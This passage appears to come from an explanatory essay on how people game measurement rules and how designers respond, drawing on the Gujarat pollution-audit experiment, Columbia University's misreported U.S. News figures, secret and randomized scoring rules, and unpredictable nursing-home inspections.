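A designer can also leave the rule as it is and check what people report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting industrial plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Dishonest auditors could lose their licence, and there was a limit on how many years in a row they could audit the same plant. But according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

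Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
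- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the agency would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Near the end of the experiment, the agency also made unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, like the exam papers that New York's teachers had raised to exactly 65.

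Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants that didn't pay them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were largest in the dirtiest plants, because honest reports exposed them to the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit. This is the study's strongest result, because the regulator wanted cleaner plants as well as more accurate scores.

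The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have other evidence that the accuracy payments helped, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

The repeated readings show how rare checks can be enough. Lying stops paying when

loss if caught > gain from the lie ÷ chance of being caught

If a false reading is worth 1,000 rupees to an auditor, and there is a one-in-five chance of a check that always exposes the lie, the auditor must stand to lose more than 5,000 rupees for lying to be unprofitable on average. An auditor who lies about ten readings has only an 11 percent chance of escaping every check. Real checks are less certain because pollution varies from week to week, so one discrepancy may be innocent, but ten in the same direction are much harder to explain.

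### Columbia's figures for U.S. News

The American publisher U.S. News & World Report ranks universities partly on figures the universities supply. Columbia University entered the ranking in 18th place in 1988. In the edition current at the start of 2022, it tied for second with Harvard and MIT.

In February 2022, Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, compared some of the university's figures with other records. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) reports large discrepancies, all of which made the university look better. For example, Columbia had reported that 96.5 percent of its non-medical faculty worked full-time, but its data for the US Department of Education suggested about 74 percent. It had also reported six students per faculty member, while U.S. News's own method gave between eight and eleven. The Week's *Columbia University acknowledges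 submitting inaccurate data for consideration in college rankings* adds that Thaddeus also questioned the figures on class sizes and on how many faculty held the highest degree in their field.

Columbia began a review. *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* said that the university couldn't finish it by the July deadline and would submit no data that year. Columbia later acknowledged that it had miscalculated some of the figures. U.S. News temporarily removed it from the ranking, according to The Harvard Crimson, and in September placed it 18th, where it had started in 1988. TIME reported that Columbia later withdrew from the ranking altogether.

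Thaddeus's comparison doesn't show whether anyone inflated the figures on purpose, but they count as gaming either way.

Columbia was in a similar position to a Gujarati plant under the old system, but without even an auditor. The university supplied its own figures and benefited if they were flattering. Thaddeus could expose the errors because Columbia had reported some of the same facts to the government, which didn't reward high numbers. He couldn't check every figure this way. For example, reporting higher spending on teaching helps a university's ranking, but U.S. News doesn't publish the amounts.

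The fall from 2nd to 18th was a heavy penalty, but it happened only because a professor chose to investigate his own employer. If such checks expose one false figure in a hundred, the penalty has to be a hundred times the gain to deter anyone. U.S. News could deter false reporting much more effectively by verifying a random sample of figures each year, as the technical agency did in Gujarat.

### The case for a secret rule

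People can't target a measure they don't know. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that a secret measure can still motivate people who understand the goal behind it, because their best plan is to do what they think the designer wants to reward. For example, a student who knows that an exam will cover the whole course, but not which questions will be on it, has a reason to study all of the material.

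The Kenyan experiment supports the first half of this. Among participants who knew what the app was predicting but not how, only 39 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, less than the 50 percent expected by chance. Among those who saw the weights, 75 percent did.

But these participants had little time to learn. Manheim expects secrecy to become less effective as people see who gets rewarded, which is how the fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out the lender's formula. He also warns that the managers who run a secret system may reveal it because somebody persuades them to or because good results make them look good too. In Colombia, scores began to pile up just below the cut-off for benefits after local officials learned the poverty formula. When a formula leaks like this, secrecy does extra harm because only people with the right connections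 can game the rule.

Manheim therefore thinks a secret measure is most useful when the designer uses it once and then replaces it, as teachers do when they write a new exam every year. Even then, pupils have an advantage if their schools know what kind of question usually comes up.

The law may also forbid secrecy. The European Union's data protection rules require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them. Someone rejected by a secret formula can't tell whether it used the wrong income figure, so they can't correct any mistake.

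### When hiding the rule makes it less accurate

Hiding the rule can increase the number of errors even if nobody leaks it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) works out when this happens and calls the increase the "price of opacity".

In the earlier exam example, every candidate could add up to 5 false points, so a published cut-off of 65 passed exactly the candidates who deserved to pass, those with a true score of at least 60.

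Now suppose the examiner hides the cut-off and candidates believe it is 62. Someone with a true score of 60 fakes two points and fails. Someone with a true score of 63 sees no need to fake anything and also fails. Every qualified candidate with a true score below 65 fails, except one who learns the real cut-off from a friend in the examiner's office. If candidates guess too high, say 67, those with a true score between 60 and 62 give up and fail.

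In this example, hiding the rule hurts an examiner who has planned for gaming but helps one who has ignored it and set the cut-off at 60. If candidates know the cut-off, everyone with a true score of at least 55 passes. If they wrongly believe it is 57, those who fake raise their scores only to 57, so only the qualified pass.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) gives a more general test. Hiding an accurate rule increases errors whenever it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule gets 3 percent of cases wrong, and hiding it would change the result for 10 percent of people. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new errors, and the error rate rises to 7 percent or more.

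In Kenya, hiding the rule did not have this effect. Even the cost-based rule was more accurate when participants couldn't see it, with a typical error of $3.71 instead of $4.13. Payments under that rule varied gradually, with no pass mark, so a wrong guess changed a payment a little instead of turning a pass into a fail.

### Random weights and random checks

A designer can also publish the measures but set their weights at random. Manheim suggests that this makes gaming any one measure less worthwhile, but Björkegren and colleagues point out that the effect depends on how people feel about risk. Suppose a bonus depends equally on two measures, and a trick adds 4 points to one of them, raising the overall score by 2. If the employer tosses a coin to decide which measure counts, the trick adds 4 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The average gain is still 2 points, so an employee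 who doesn't mind risk has just as much reason to use the trick.

Manheim also suggests choosing some of the weights afterwards. This can do more, because the employer can discard a measure that people have obviously gamed. Employees who know this in advance have less reason to game the measures. But whoever chooses the weights can also favour friends, or appear to, so Manheim recommends giving the choice to someone who isn't directly involved and making the process public.

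Both methods also leave people less sure of what to work on. Björkegren and colleagues chose not to randomise their own rule because people facing a random rule don't know how it will evaluate them.

Random checks avoid most of these problems. Everyone in Gujarat knew the legal limit and the chance of a second reading, and only which readings would be checked was secret. There was no formula to leak, and last year's choices didn't help anyone guess this year's.

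Inspectors usually arrive at American nursing homes unannounced, but often on a fairly regular schedule, so homes can predict roughly when to expect them. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. They estimate that making the timing unpredictable could increase effort as much as conducting 12 percent more inspections would, and that inspections would remain nearly as informative about quality.

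### What each tool requires

Gujarat's reform could work because a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place. The plants didn't pay that team, and auditors who disagreed with it stood to lose money. Central marking in New York similarly gave exam papers to teachers with no connection to the students. Columbia's student numbers were just as easy to check, but no one was responsible for checking them.

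The cost-based rule in Kenya didn't require catching or penalizing anyone, because people stopped changing how many texts they sent when the effort outweighed the reward. But the researchers still needed honest answers about income from the people whose data they used to build the rule, so they asked before any reward depended on the answer. Applicants would probably report higher incomes to a lender who asked during a loan application.

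Secrecy seems to require the least of the designer, who doesn't need to measure costs or hire inspectors. But everyone who knows the rule has to keep quiet, which gets harder as the rule becomes more valuable.

### When nobody can observe the target

None of these tools can make up for a target that nobody can observe, even in a sample. Suppose U.S. News wants to rank universities by how much their students learn to think for themselves. It could find out how much it costs a university to reduce its class sizes or hire more full-time staff. But the Kenyan method chooses weights by comparing predictions with true values, which U.S. News wouldn't have. Choosing measures that are hard to fake wouldn't solve the problem, because a measure such as the year a university was founded can be impossible to change and still be a poor guide to what its students learn.

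Inspectors would have the same difficulty. They can count and recount the students in a seminar, but that doesn't show what the students learned. If inspections make the figures accurate and the rewards stay high, universities may put more effort into whatever the figures measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers do when a bonus depends on a test. Secrecy wouldn't help either, because U.S. News couldn't tell whether its hidden formula worked or whether universities had already found a way round it.

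Thaddeus had shown that some of Columbia's figures were wrong, but he didn't believe that the right ones would measure how good a university is. In a remark quoted in Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League education* (2022), he asked whether it made sense to conclude from Columbia's corrected position that it was the 18th best American university, worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley, and said that of course it didn't.

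For such cases, Manheim suggests adding human judgement, or rewarding people only for reaching a minimum standard so they have less reason to maximize a number. Judges can be flattered, though, and a minimum standard creates a cut-off. His last option is to stop measuring, which he recommends when a bad measure would do more harm than having no measure.
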